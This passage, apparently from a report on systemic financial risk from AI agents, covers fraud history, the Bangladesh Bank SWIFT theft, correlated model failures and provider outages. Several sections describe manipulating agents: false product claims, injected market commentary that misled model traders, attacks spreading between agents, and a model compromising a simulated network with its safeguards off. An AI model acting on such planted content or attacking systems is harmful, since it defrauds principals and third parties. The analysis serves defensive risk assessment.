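Stopping an AI agent does not prevent losses from contracts it has already signed. If a flaw in one purchasing product led it to sign bad contracts for a thousand firms, the developer might fix the flaw in a day, but the contracts would remain. Releasing the firms from them would shift the loss to suppliers, some of whom would already have hired staff or bought materials to fill the orders.

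### When purchasing stops or everyone leaves at once

If a firm's purchasing agents stopped, deliveries would continue for a while because suppliers would still be filling earlier orders. Suppose a bakery orders flour every day, each order takes ten days to arrive, and the bakery keeps five days of spare stock. If its agent stops for two days, the spare stock covers the gap. If the agent stops for eight days, deliveries pause from day 10 and the spare stock runs out around day 15, leaving the bakery without flour for about three days. Stock levels would look normal for the first ten days, so somebody has to monitor orders as well to catch the problem before then.

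Employees could place the orders by phone if the firm still has people who know the suppliers and are allowed to buy. That may be harder for a firm that has used agents for years. A shop with a day's stock of fresh food would have much less time to react than a factory with a month's supply of screws.

A different problem arises if the agents keep working but all drop the same supplier. Suppose a mill sells equal amounts to 40 bakeries, and 30 of them use agents that consult the same credit-rating service. The service wrongly reports that the mill is close to bankruptcy. Each agent sensibly moves its orders elsewhere, and the mill loses 75% of its sales in a day. It may then go bankrupt because of the false report. The other mills receive more orders than they can fill, so some bakeries have to wait or pay more.

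Human buyers might read the same report, but some would be on holiday, some would phone the mill, and others would give an old supplier another month. Those delays would give the mill time to correct the error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's government, that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can address. Each bakery could reduce the risk by having its agent cut orders gradually, but the mill doesn't control its customers' agents.

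None of the experiments described here tested an outage of purchasing agents or the sudden loss of a supplier, so these examples show what could happen but not how likely it is. A firm could learn something about its dependence on its purchasing agent by switching the agent off for a day and seeing whether staff can still place orders.

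## Fraud and theft after banking moved online

Since the 1990s banks have let customers pay through websites, phones and apps, and each new channel has given thieves another way to steal. Online banking is therefore the closest large-scale test of whether adding points of attack makes finance fragile. The UK has some of the best evidence, because its card fraud figures go back to 1991 and show which kinds of fraud grew as others became harder.

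### Chip cards push fraud online

A magnetic strip gives a shop the same data every time, so a thief who copies the strip has a working card. A chip is much harder to copy, and chip and PIN also requires the customer to type in a secret number. British banks introduced the system between 2003 and 2006. Losses from card fraud in British shops fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to *Card fraud up by a quarter*.

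Total card losses still rose in 2007. Copied magnetic strips continued to work in countries without chip readers, and fraud abroad on British cards grew by 77% in a year. Thieves also used stolen card numbers online and by phone, where the shop cannot check the chip. Losses from this card-not-present fraud were £150.8 million in 2004, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and £328.4 million in 2008, according to Electronic Payments International.

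Some of that increase would have happened without the chip, because people were shopping online more. Online credit card payments had already grown fivefold between 1999 and 2004.

Chip and PIN also created new points of attack. British customers had signed for purchases and used their PINs only at cash machines. Once they began typing PINs into shop terminals, criminals tampered with the terminals to record the PINs. Most cards still carried a copy of the magnetic strip's data, so a thief with that copy and the PIN could forge a card and withdraw cash. Counterfeit card fraud rose after the rollout and took about five years to return to its earlier level.

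The table shows British card losses over two decades. The 2004 share comes from Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls*, and the figures from 2016 onward come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banking trade association.

| Year | Card fraud losses | Of which card-not-present | Losses as a share of card spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £504 million | £150.8 million | 0.141% |
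| 2008 | £609.9 million | £328.4 million | 0.12% |
| 2016 | £618.1 million | £432.3 million | 0.084% |
| 2021 | £524.5 million | £412.5 million | 0.063% |
| 2025 | £594.9 million | £423.5 million | 0.057% |

Losses rose by 18% between 2004 and 2025, which is less than inflation, and the share of spending lost fell by 60%. That share had already more than halved between 1991 and about 2000, when it was 0.145% (Levi and Handley, 2002). It was down to 0.063% in the first half of 2012, according to Electronic Payments International, but then rose again.

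Card fraud now affects more people but takes less from each. The number of cases more than doubled, from 1.8 million in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

### Passwords, malware and one-time codes

Early online banking relied mainly on passwords, which thieves could steal with fake emails or with malware that recorded what customers typed. British losses from online banking fraud rose 132% in 2008 to £52.5 million (ITPro, *Online banking fraud rises by 132 per cent*) and reached £59.7 million in 2009 (Virus Bulletin, *Overall fall in fraud, but online banking losses rise*, 2010).

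Banks responded by asking for a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code sent to the customer's phone, so that a thief with only the password could not get in. Card companies added a similar step to online shopping, a password that the bank checks after the checkout page. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* reports that card-not-present losses fell from £328.4 million in 2008 to £245.8 million in 2012, despite an 11% rise in 2012, and that the industry credited this step for the fall. It also warns that official statistics miss an unknown amount of fraud. British customers made 483,666 complaints about disputed charges in the first half of 2012.

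European law has required strong authentication for many electronic payments since 2020. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule does not apply. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the shops, but it is large enough to suggest that strong authentication helps prevent fraud.

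Criminals then turned to the people who receive the codes. By 2016 banks were stopping most malware attacks on online accounts, and criminals were posing as well-known companies to deceive customers directly, according to Professional Security. Thieves now commonly persuade victims to read out a one-time code, which lets them add the victim's card to a digital wallet on another phone. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, saw phishing attempts at nine British institutions rise by 140% in 2025, while malware declined.

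Fraud losses through internet banking peaked at £159.7 million in 2020 and fell to £52.6 million in 2025, almost exactly the 2008 figure. They fell partly because customers moved to mobile apps. Losses through those apps rose from £5.7 million in 2016 to £49 million in 2024, then fell for the first time in 2025. Losses across internet, telephone and mobile banking totalled £104.4 million that year, down from £199.5 million in 2021.

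### Instant transfers and persuaded customers

In May 2008 British banks launched Faster Payments, which moves money between accounts almost at once. The industry said at the time that the system had not increased that year's online banking fraud, according to Silicon UK. The larger effect came later, through authorized push payment fraud, in which thieves persuade an account's owner to send the money and so don't need to break into the account. By the time victims realize what has happened, the thief has often withdrawn the money, as Professional Security explains.

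British banks first counted these frauds in 2017 and found losses of £236 million, according to Mortgage Solutions (2018). In a comparable series that starts in 2020, losses rose from £420.7 million in the first year to £576.4 million in 2025. Faster Payments carried 80% of the 2025 total.

UK Finance divides the frauds into two groups, which have moved in opposite directions:

| Kind of fraud | Example | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
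|---|---|---|---|
| The victim means to pay someone genuine, but the money goes to a thief | A fake message saying that a builder has changed banks | £220.3 million | £139.3 million |
| The money goes to the intended payee, who is a fraud | A seller who never sends the goods | £200.5 million | £437.2 million |

Banks defend against the first kind by comparing the name the customer typed with the name on the account and warning the customer if the two differ. This check is little use against the second kind, because the name matches and the customer believes the story. Part of the rise in the second kind is due to delayed reporting, since victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realize what happened and report it.

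The AP2 tests by Louck and colleagues showed a similar split between redirected payments and false claims about real products. If fraud against agents develops as bank transfer fraud did, simple checks will probably reduce redirected payments, and dishonest sellers will account for a larger share of the losses.

Even with instant transfers, fraud remains a small share of all payments. The EBA reports losses of €4.2 billion across the European Economic Area in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. In the first half of 2023, the rate was 0.031% for cards and 0.001% for bank transfers, according to The Paypers. Despite their lower rate, transfers account for more of the losses than cards do because they are often large, as Payment Expert (2025) points out. Customers bore about 85% of the transfer losses in 2024.

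*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, which compares 2019 with 2012, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of crimes. The value of payment fraud more than doubled over those seven years, but its share of payments fell slightly.

### Thirty-five orders to the New York Fed

Totals for millions of small frauds say little about a single attack on an institution that others depend on. The best-known test came in February 2016, when hackers tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank. The bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment orders over SWIFT, a messaging network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use. The Reuters reporters Das and Spicer reconstructed what happened:

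1. In January hackers obtained the login of a SWIFT operator at Bangladesh Bank, installed six kinds of malware and made several test runs. The bank had no firewall.
2. On Thursday, February 4, after most staff in Dhaka had left for the weekend, they sent 35 payment orders within about four hours.
3. The New York Fed rejected all 35 because they did not name the banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the names and sent the orders again.
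4. Five of the new orders went through automatically, for $101 million. The Fed did not pay the other 30.
5. That evening Fed staff sent Dhaka a question about 12 of the orders. It was nearly 4 a.m. there, and the malware had disabled the printer that normally printed SWIFT messages. An official who came in on Friday assumed that the printer had broken.
6. On Saturday staff in Dhaka managed to print the messages and discovered the theft. They emailed, phoned and faxed the Fed, using contacts that it monitored only on weekdays.
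7. On Monday they got SWIFT working and asked for the money back. By that evening in New York, the Fed had alerted the other banks involved, but $81 million had already reached the Philippines, where it disappeared into casinos.

The hackers tried to send the remaining $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but they misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, asked for clarification, according to Fortune (2016), and the money came back.

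Luck also helped stop the 30 unpaid orders. Hundreds of millions of dollars were supposed to go to a bank in the Philippines whose address included the word "Jupiter". An oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions had the same name, so Fed staff looked more closely. One person familiar with the events called it a "total fluke". The four payments that reached the Philippines also contained the word, but the money had gone by the time staff questioned them.

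The orders were suspicious even without that coincidence. Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed only 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day and none to an individual. Then 35 arrived in one morning, New York time, most of them to individuals. Card companies could already flag such changes as they happened, but the Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the next day.

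In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), the Fed defended itself by saying that SWIFT had fully authenticated the orders. Bangladesh Bank called the payments a "major lapse" by the Fed. They could both be right, because the authentication showed that the orders came through the bank's account, but not that anyone at the bank wanted to send them. A signed AP2 mandate has much the same limitation.

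The Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for the roughly 250 institutions that have accounts with it. In 2016, SWIFT started its Customer Security Programme, which sets mandatory security controls for SWIFT users and requires them to report each year whether they comply. SWIFT later offered a service that can hold unusual orders before they leave a bank.

Attacks on other banks continued. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 announcement, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, alleges that the same group tried to steal at least $1 billion from banks between 2015 and 2018. In 2016 and 2017, years before AI agents, the group also posed as recruiters in emails to defense contractors. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 used a similar trick, a job offer from a fictitious company.

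The theft was a disaster for Bangladesh Bank, whose governor resigned, but other payments continued. The New York Fed handled about $800 billion in payments a day, so even the full $951 million would have been only 0.12% of one day's total.

### Why the losses stayed small

The history of online banking partly supports both sides of the argument about agents. New channels brought new kinds of fraud, and total losses have risen. But losses grew more slowly than payments, and no wave of online fraud has stopped a large economy's payments.

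Part of the explanation is that each victim required some separate effort. For example, the victim of a British romance scam makes 9.7 payments on average while the criminal builds up trust. That takes labor, whereas a false claim on a product page can deceive each additional agent with almost no extra work. The difference may shrink as criminals use AI to talk to human victims too.

Frauds against people are not independent, however, because criminals copy methods that work, and changes in shopping and reporting affect many cases at once. British banks recorded about 2.7 million cases of unauthorized fraud in 2023 and 3.4 million in 2024, a rise of 26%. If the cases had been independent, chance alone would typically have changed the total by about 1,650, or 0.06%. But the increase was spread over a year, which gave banks time to respond, and losses rose only 5%.

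Several protections also limited the damage. British banks blocked 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorized fraud in 2025. Customers got a full refund in more than 98% of the cases that succeeded, according to UK Finance. Some of these protections would work less well if the customer were software.

Card payments can be reversed whether a person or an agent starts them, but an agent that pays by x402 loses that protection. Spending limits also work well for agents, because ordinary software enforces them in the same way whoever is paying. Reimbursement is less certain, because the UK's rules for push payments are written for cases where a fraudster deceived a person.

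### Fraud scoring when customers use agents

Fraud scoring depends most on the customer being human. A scoring system estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent by comparing it with what the customer usually does. According to Out-Law, the British industry in 2003 attributed much of a fall in card fraud to systems that tracked unusual spending. Newer systems also monitor how a customer behaves during a banking session, and can detect an impostor who has the right password.

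An agent does not type or scroll the way its principal does, so some of those signals stop working. Suppose one banking session in 1,000 is fraudulent. Half of the fraudulent sessions look automated, but only one in 1,000 honest sessions does. About a third of automated-looking sessions are then fraudulent, and a bank could reasonably stop them all for a check. If agents ran 5% of honest sessions, only about 1% of automated-looking sessions would be fraudulent, and stopping them all would interrupt about a hundred honest customers for each fraud.

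Many banks do not seem ready for AI agents. In a Darwinium survey of 500 fraud and security leaders in the US and UK, 52% of the banks could not tell legitimate agents from malicious ones, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. Across all the organizations surveyed, 48% let legitimate agents in by default and 31% blocked them unless someone had explicitly allowed them. Darwinium sells fraud prevention, so it benefits if banks worry about agents.

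Banks can recover some of the lost information. If agents sign their requests, as in Visa's protocol, a bank could tell known agents from unknown software. It could then learn each agent's usual behavior, and an agent that buys the same groceries every week might be more predictable than a person.

This helps more against stolen credentials than against deception. A deceived agent pays from its usual servers with its usual key, so the session looks normal. Banks already have this problem with customers who pay a fraudster from their own phone, particularly when the first payments are small. The scoring system can still flag an unusual payee or amount. That would probably have caught the Bangladesh orders, but not a runner's agent buying a $115 pair of shoes instead of an $85 pair.

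### A new channel or a new decision-maker

Online banking changed how customers sent instructions, but they still decided whom to pay and how much. An agent can make those decisions for them. As RUSI points out, the more judgment people delegate to AI, the less a fraudster needs to fool them directly.

The British record suggests that fraudsters switch targets when one becomes too difficult. They stole card data until chips made the copied data less useful, then stole passwords until banks required codes, and then persuaded customers to hand over the codes or send the money. Fraud will probably shift toward agents if they prove easier to fool than people. Otherwise, criminals can keep targeting the people the agents act for, for instance by persuading them to tell their agents to pay.

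In that second case an agent might help. British investment and romance scams cost £260.7 million in 2025, nearly half of all push payment losses, and their victims often ignore warnings from the bank. An agent that questioned the investment before paying would be one more obstacle for the fraudster. But it would have to challenge its own principal, who might overrule it if they trusted the fraudster.

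The pace of change may also be different with agents. Counterfeit card fraud took about five years to fall back after chip and PIN arrived, and internet banking losses did not peak until 2020. Banks could tolerate those delays because losses stayed manageable while they improved their defenses. Agents have multiplied much faster, although from a very low base.

Finally, a record without a payment collapse is weak evidence of how rare collapses are. If the chance of a collapse were the same every year, 25 years without one would rule out only chances above about 11% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. An average of one collapse a decade would still be compatible with that record. Records from other countries could narrow the range of possible chances, but only if their risks were largely independent.

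In May 2017, the North Korean group accused of the Bangladesh theft allegedly released WannaCry, a program that spread by itself among computers running vulnerable versions of Windows and locked their files. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Unlike the bank theft, which took weeks of preparation against one victim, WannaCry could reuse the same flaw on every vulnerable machine it reached.

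## Many agents on a few models and providers

WannaCry spread so widely because hundreds of thousands of computers had the same flaw. AI agents may share flaws too, since most run on models from a handful of companies. Two strangers' shopping agents may use the same model, read the same product pages and keep the same default settings.

Agents that behave alike can make the same mistake even when their software works as intended, for example by trusting the same false review. Agents that depend on the same provider can all stop at once, or all come under an intruder's control, even if they normally behave differently. Giving agents different instructions may make their mistakes less alike, but it won't keep them running when their provider's servers are down.

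### Why shared failures do not average out

Losses from many agents average out only if the agents fail independently. Suppose that every agent's daily loss has the same variance and every pair of agents has the same correlation. The variance of the average loss per agent is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of agents. σ² is the variance of one agent's loss, or how much that loss changes from day to day. ρ is the correlation between two agents' losses, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. As N grows, the part divided by N shrinks, but ρσ² stays the same. The formula is the earlier one for defrauded households, rewritten for an average.

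If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance per day of losing $100, together they lose an average of $10,000 a day, however correlated their losses are.

| Correlation | Expected daily loss | Standard deviation of the daily loss | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | about $1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | $10,000 | about $31,500 | 10 |
| 1 | $10,000 | about $99,500 | 1 |

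The last column is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. At a correlation of 0.1, the total varies as much as if there were ten independent agents, each with $100,000 at stake. Even with a million agents, the equivalent number of independent agents would still be ten.

The standard deviation does not show how bad the worst day is. A correlation of 0.1 could mean that about 11% of the agents fail together on one day in eleven, at a cost of $109,000, and that none fail on other days. It could also mean that about 90 agents fail independently on a normal day, but all 10,000 fail on roughly one day in a thousand, at a cost of $1 million. The average loss and the standard deviation are the same in both cases. A company with $200,000 in reserve could cover the worst day in the first case but not in the second.

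Rare total failures are also hard to detect in advance. There is about a 70% chance that a year would pass without one, and the failures recorded that year would look independent.

### Whether better models make more similar choices

Using different models might make agents' mistakes less correlated, but possibly not by much. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

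Buying an underpriced asset is sensible, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained. They then compared what was left in all 21 pairs of models. The higher two models scored on general benchmarks, the more their remaining trading was correlated. Regressions on capability and shared provider explained 47.5% of the differences between pairs when capability was measured with one benchmark, and 58% with another. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

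Ross and colleagues also calculated that averaging over any number of models could reduce the variance of the remaining behavior from 0.021 for a single model to no less than 0.010. That implies an average correlation between models of just under 0.5, so averaging over a large group of different models would reduce the variance about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

This is only moderately strong evidence. Two good models might behave similarly because both react sensibly to the same analyst, rather than because they share a mistake. The 21 pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them. The researchers list two models from each of four companies, so at most four pairs had a provider in common, too few to rule out a provider effect. They cite a larger study of more than 350 models, in which Kim and colleagues found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers and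 attributed it to shared architectures.

Capable models can still differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to a particular trick. In the shopping tests by Louck and colleagues, false product claims often worked on GPT-5.5 but rarely on Claude Opus 5.

### A market where every trader reads the same commentary

Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market with one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest placed random orders. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the market price and the true value.

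When the information was sound, the price followed the true value more closely as models replaced random traders. The models' similar behavior helped here because they all pushed the price toward that value.

In another version, every model read eight comments each round saying that its estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and that it should trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, a model that followed this advice would estimate it at about 92 to 96, and would sell at a price of 100 when it should have bought. With only models trading, the tracking error was five to seven times the baseline from random traders.

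| Model | Tracking error with sound information, models only | Orders in the right direction with neutral commentary | Orders in the right direction with false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Flash-Lite in the first column) | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

The ranking in the first column mostly reflects how large an order each model placed for a given price gap. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, placed the most orders in the wrong direction when the commentary was false, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

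Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture would have done better. The researchers ran each setting five times with sound information and three times with the added commentary. They gave every model the same false text in every round, so the results show how much damage a shared source could do, but not how often one goes wrong. A mixture of models might not help much if they all believed that source.

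The random traders did not read the commentary. People who read eight unanimous comments a round might have sold too, so the experiment can't show that models are worse than human traders in this situation.

### A shock that more agents cannot dilute

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity, prove a more general result about shared shocks. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of all outcomes. This measure captures rare total failures that a standard deviation can obscure.

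In their model, an agent's loss has an independent part with mean μ and a shared part that costs every agent M with probability p. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

Here 1 − τ is the fraction of outcomes that count as the worst, and p must be no larger than it. Suppose a shared fault costs every agent $100 on one day in 1,000, and independent mistakes cost each agent an average of 90 cents a day. The average daily loss is $1 per agent. Over the worst 1% of days it is 100 × 0.001/0.01 + 0.90, or $10.90, even with 10 million agents. If independent mistakes caused the whole $1, the average over the worst 1% of days would fall toward $1 as the number of agents grew.

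An attack may also spread from agent to agent. If each agent works with c others on average, and the attack succeeds on each of them with probability q, a compromised agent compromises about cq more. The outbreak stays small unless cq exceeds 1, in which case it can reach a fraction S of all agents, where S = 1 − e^(−cqS). For example, if each agent works with four others, an attack that succeeds 20% of the time dies out, but one that succeeds 40% of the time can reach 64% of the agents.

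Using different models helps in this case, because an attack that works on one may fail on another. Splitting the agents into ten isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to 6.4% of all agents, but an attacker who can start outbreaks in all ten still reaches 64%, the same share as without the split.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that react to each other's behavior. If each agent adds half of its peers' average loss to its own, both the expected loss and the expected shortfall double. If agents copy each other more in a crisis, they can develop a shared risk even when they all run different models.

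Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when harm cannot be undone, only prevention, or exposing fewer agents to the shared fault, lowers this remaining risk. This follows from their assumption that checks act only after the harmful action. A check that held a payment before it settled would count as prevention, so the result is a weaker case against monitoring than it first appears.

They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before problems occur. But their numbers are illustrative, and the theorem does not show how often a shared fault occurs. If a shared fault occurred once in a thousand years instead of once in a thousand days, limiting dependence would be much less useful.

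### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do some harm even without an attack or a fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

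If two hiring firms use the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same list, including any mistakes in the ranking. Its own evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be more accurate than either firm's human evaluator and be each firm's best choice, yet lead to worse hires overall than if both firms had used their human evaluators.

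Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires. These averages come from a standard model in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor (0.5 for the humans and 0.46 for the algorithm).

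| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would get if both used their own evaluators. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would always give the firms the two best people.

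The harm in this example is under 1%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when every firm makes its own best choice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. Their result covers a broader version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. They call this reassuring, although losing half would still be a lot.

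Their limit assumes that a ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that without this assumption the loss can be arbitrarily large. An attacker who planted false claims in a shared ranking of suppliers could break the assumption, so the limit is much less reassuring about deliberate deception than about ordinary mistakes.

### How much one user's agent differs from another's

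Agents in real use differ from one another more than the models in a laboratory test do. One user has a tight budget, another has an old account with a particular shop, and a third has connected their agent to a price-comparison service. Because of these differences, two agents running the same model could make different choices, and an attack might work only on agents that have certain instructions or tools.

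In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) uses a simulation to estimate the effect for agents that manage investments. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from each client's circumstances, and that the correlation between models is close to the one Ross and colleagues found. Provider concentration is based on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider accounted for 80.5% of use. With these figures, the views of any large number of agents are as varied as those of about 2.0 independent investors.

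Kohli's formula puts the figure at 1.2 if clients' circumstances made no difference, and at about 6 if they accounted for 80% of the variation. Under the 40% assumption, spreading clients over very many providers would raise the figure only from 2.0 to 3.5. Personal circumstances could therefore matter more than the number of providers, but only if agents take them into account.

Kohli also finds that varied views would not prevent a market-wide sell-off. Differences of opinion mostly move money from one stock to another. In the simulation, large falls came from automatic rules, such as one that sells shares when prices become too volatile. If all agents have the same volatility limit, they sell together.

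Using more providers made the worst agent-driven falls 0.2% larger. Varying the rules' settings, spreading trades over several days and limiting how much agents could trade together made them 63% smaller. This complicates Nagaraj and Lee's recommendation, because agents on ten different models could still fail together if their developers copied the same default settings.

These results come from one independent researcher's simulation and depend on how it models investors, but the underlying point probably applies to payments too. Google's sample AP2 agent leaves its spending limits empty, so agents copied from it would have the same weakness whichever model they used.

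A shared provider also makes flaws easier to repair. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited about two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once.

The provider may also notice problems that its customers cannot. Suppose an agent's error rate on invoices rises from 1% to 3%. A firm with 20 invoices a day would go from one error every five days to three, which could easily be chance. For a provider that handled 100,000 invoices a day, errors would rise from 1,000 a day to 3,000. But to notice the rise, the provider would have to learn which payments were wrong, and customers may not find out for weeks.

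### When a provider's servers stop

When a model provider's servers stop responding, customers keep their money, but their agents' orders and payments wait until service returns or people take over.

A model provider that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a firm had an equally reliable backup that failed independently, both would be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. But the two providers may rent computers from the same cloud company. If 10% of each provider's downtime came from faults that stopped both, both would be down at once for about 53 minutes a year, roughly a hundred times as long.

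The backup also has to handle everyone who switches to it at the same time. If a provider with 80% of the market failed and all its customers moved to the others, demand on those providers would rise to five times its normal level, and they might slow down or fail too. A merchant that keeps a second x402 facilitator in reserve has the same problem if most other merchants choose the same reserve.

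### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The update crashed the computers by making the software read memory it should not have. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. These included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

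CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many crashed computers could not start properly to download the fix, so staff had to restart them by hand and delete the faulty file. A shared provider can repair all its customers' systems at once only if those systems can still receive the fix.

The incident had all the features of a systemic failure, although it involved no attacker or AI agent. The computers shared a component, the fault reached them faster than people could react, nobody could undo the crashes quickly, and other services depended on the machines. It also shows that a product can run on a small share of all computers but on many of the important ones.

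A faulty update to an AI model might be easier to undo, because the provider could switch its servers back to the old version. It might also take longer to notice than a crashed computer, because an agent that has become slightly worse at spotting fake invoices keeps working and pays some of them. Restoring the old model would not reverse those payments.

### An intruder at the provider

An intruder who controls a provider could compromise many of its customers' agents at once by changing the model, altering the instructions that agents receive, or tampering with a tool they all use. In Kohli's simulation, a compromised provider's reach is about 5.7 times as large at the market's present concentration as in a diversified market. Kohli's results therefore give some support to using more providers, although doing so did little to prevent a market-wide sell-off.

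A software update channel that delivers repairs to every customer can also deliver an attack. In 2020 intruders added hidden code to updates from SolarWinds, whose software manages company networks. SolarWinds said up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to compromise nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. They exploited far fewer organizations than they had access to, perhaps because they wanted to avoid detection and because each further intrusion took skilled work.

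That work is becoming cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The model's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

Nagaraj and Lee show why a widely used model attracts attackers. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to develop and would steal $1 from every agent on a model. It would lose money against 10,000 agents but bring in ten times its cost against a million. If those million agents were split equally among ten models that each required a separate attack, each attack would bring in only the $100,000 it cost. But if each attack cost $1,000, an attacker could target all ten models for $10,000 and still steal $1 million. Using many models therefore protects less as attacks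 become cheaper, unless each model is also harder to break into.

### How much British finance relies on shared suppliers

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, October 2026) presents the fourth survey of AI by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full set of questions, including those about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

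Few of the firms let agents act freely:

| What a firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9% expected to be using agents for sensitive tasks, such as starting payments or executing trades, within the coming year. For now, a flaw shared by all these agents would therefore mostly produce bad advice, which a person would have a chance to reject.

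Dependence on suppliers is more advanced. Outside companies provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms considered highly material, their share rose from 35% to 53%. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. In the previous survey, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 73% and the three largest model providers for 44%, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). Different firms answered the two surveys, so part of the increase may reflect who responded.

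Counting relationships can also understate concentration, because a bank that gives one supplier 95% of its work and another 5% still counts as having two relationships. The market for models looks much more concentrated when measured by spending. Kohli cites a 2025 estimate, not limited to British finance, that three providers received 88% of what businesses spent on models. A count also doesn't show whether a bank with two cloud providers could move its work from one to the other during an outage.

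Of the firms surveyed, 57% rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be so within one to three years. Around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and 34% said that limited transparency about outside systems was holding back their use. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise warns that cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of providers increase operational risk for companies and public authorities in the euro area.

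An outage at a major supplier could therefore disrupt important work at many British financial firms even though almost none of them let an agent send money by itself.

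## Flash crashes in automated trading

Stock and futures exchanges let software trade without human approval long before AI agents existed. Several times since 2010, prices have collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what traders call flash crashes. The programs involved did not need to cooperate to cause a crash, and most of them followed their owners' instructions.

### How automated selling feeds on itself

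Some trading programs sell when the price falls. The simplest example is a stop order, an instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level. Suppose $100 million of sales lowers a price by 1%, and every 1% fall triggers $50 million of automated sales. Bad news that lowers the price by 1% then causes a further fall of 0.5%, which causes one of 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, if each fall causes another that is *f* times as large, an initial fall of *x* grows to *x*/(1 − *f*), provided *f* is less than 1.

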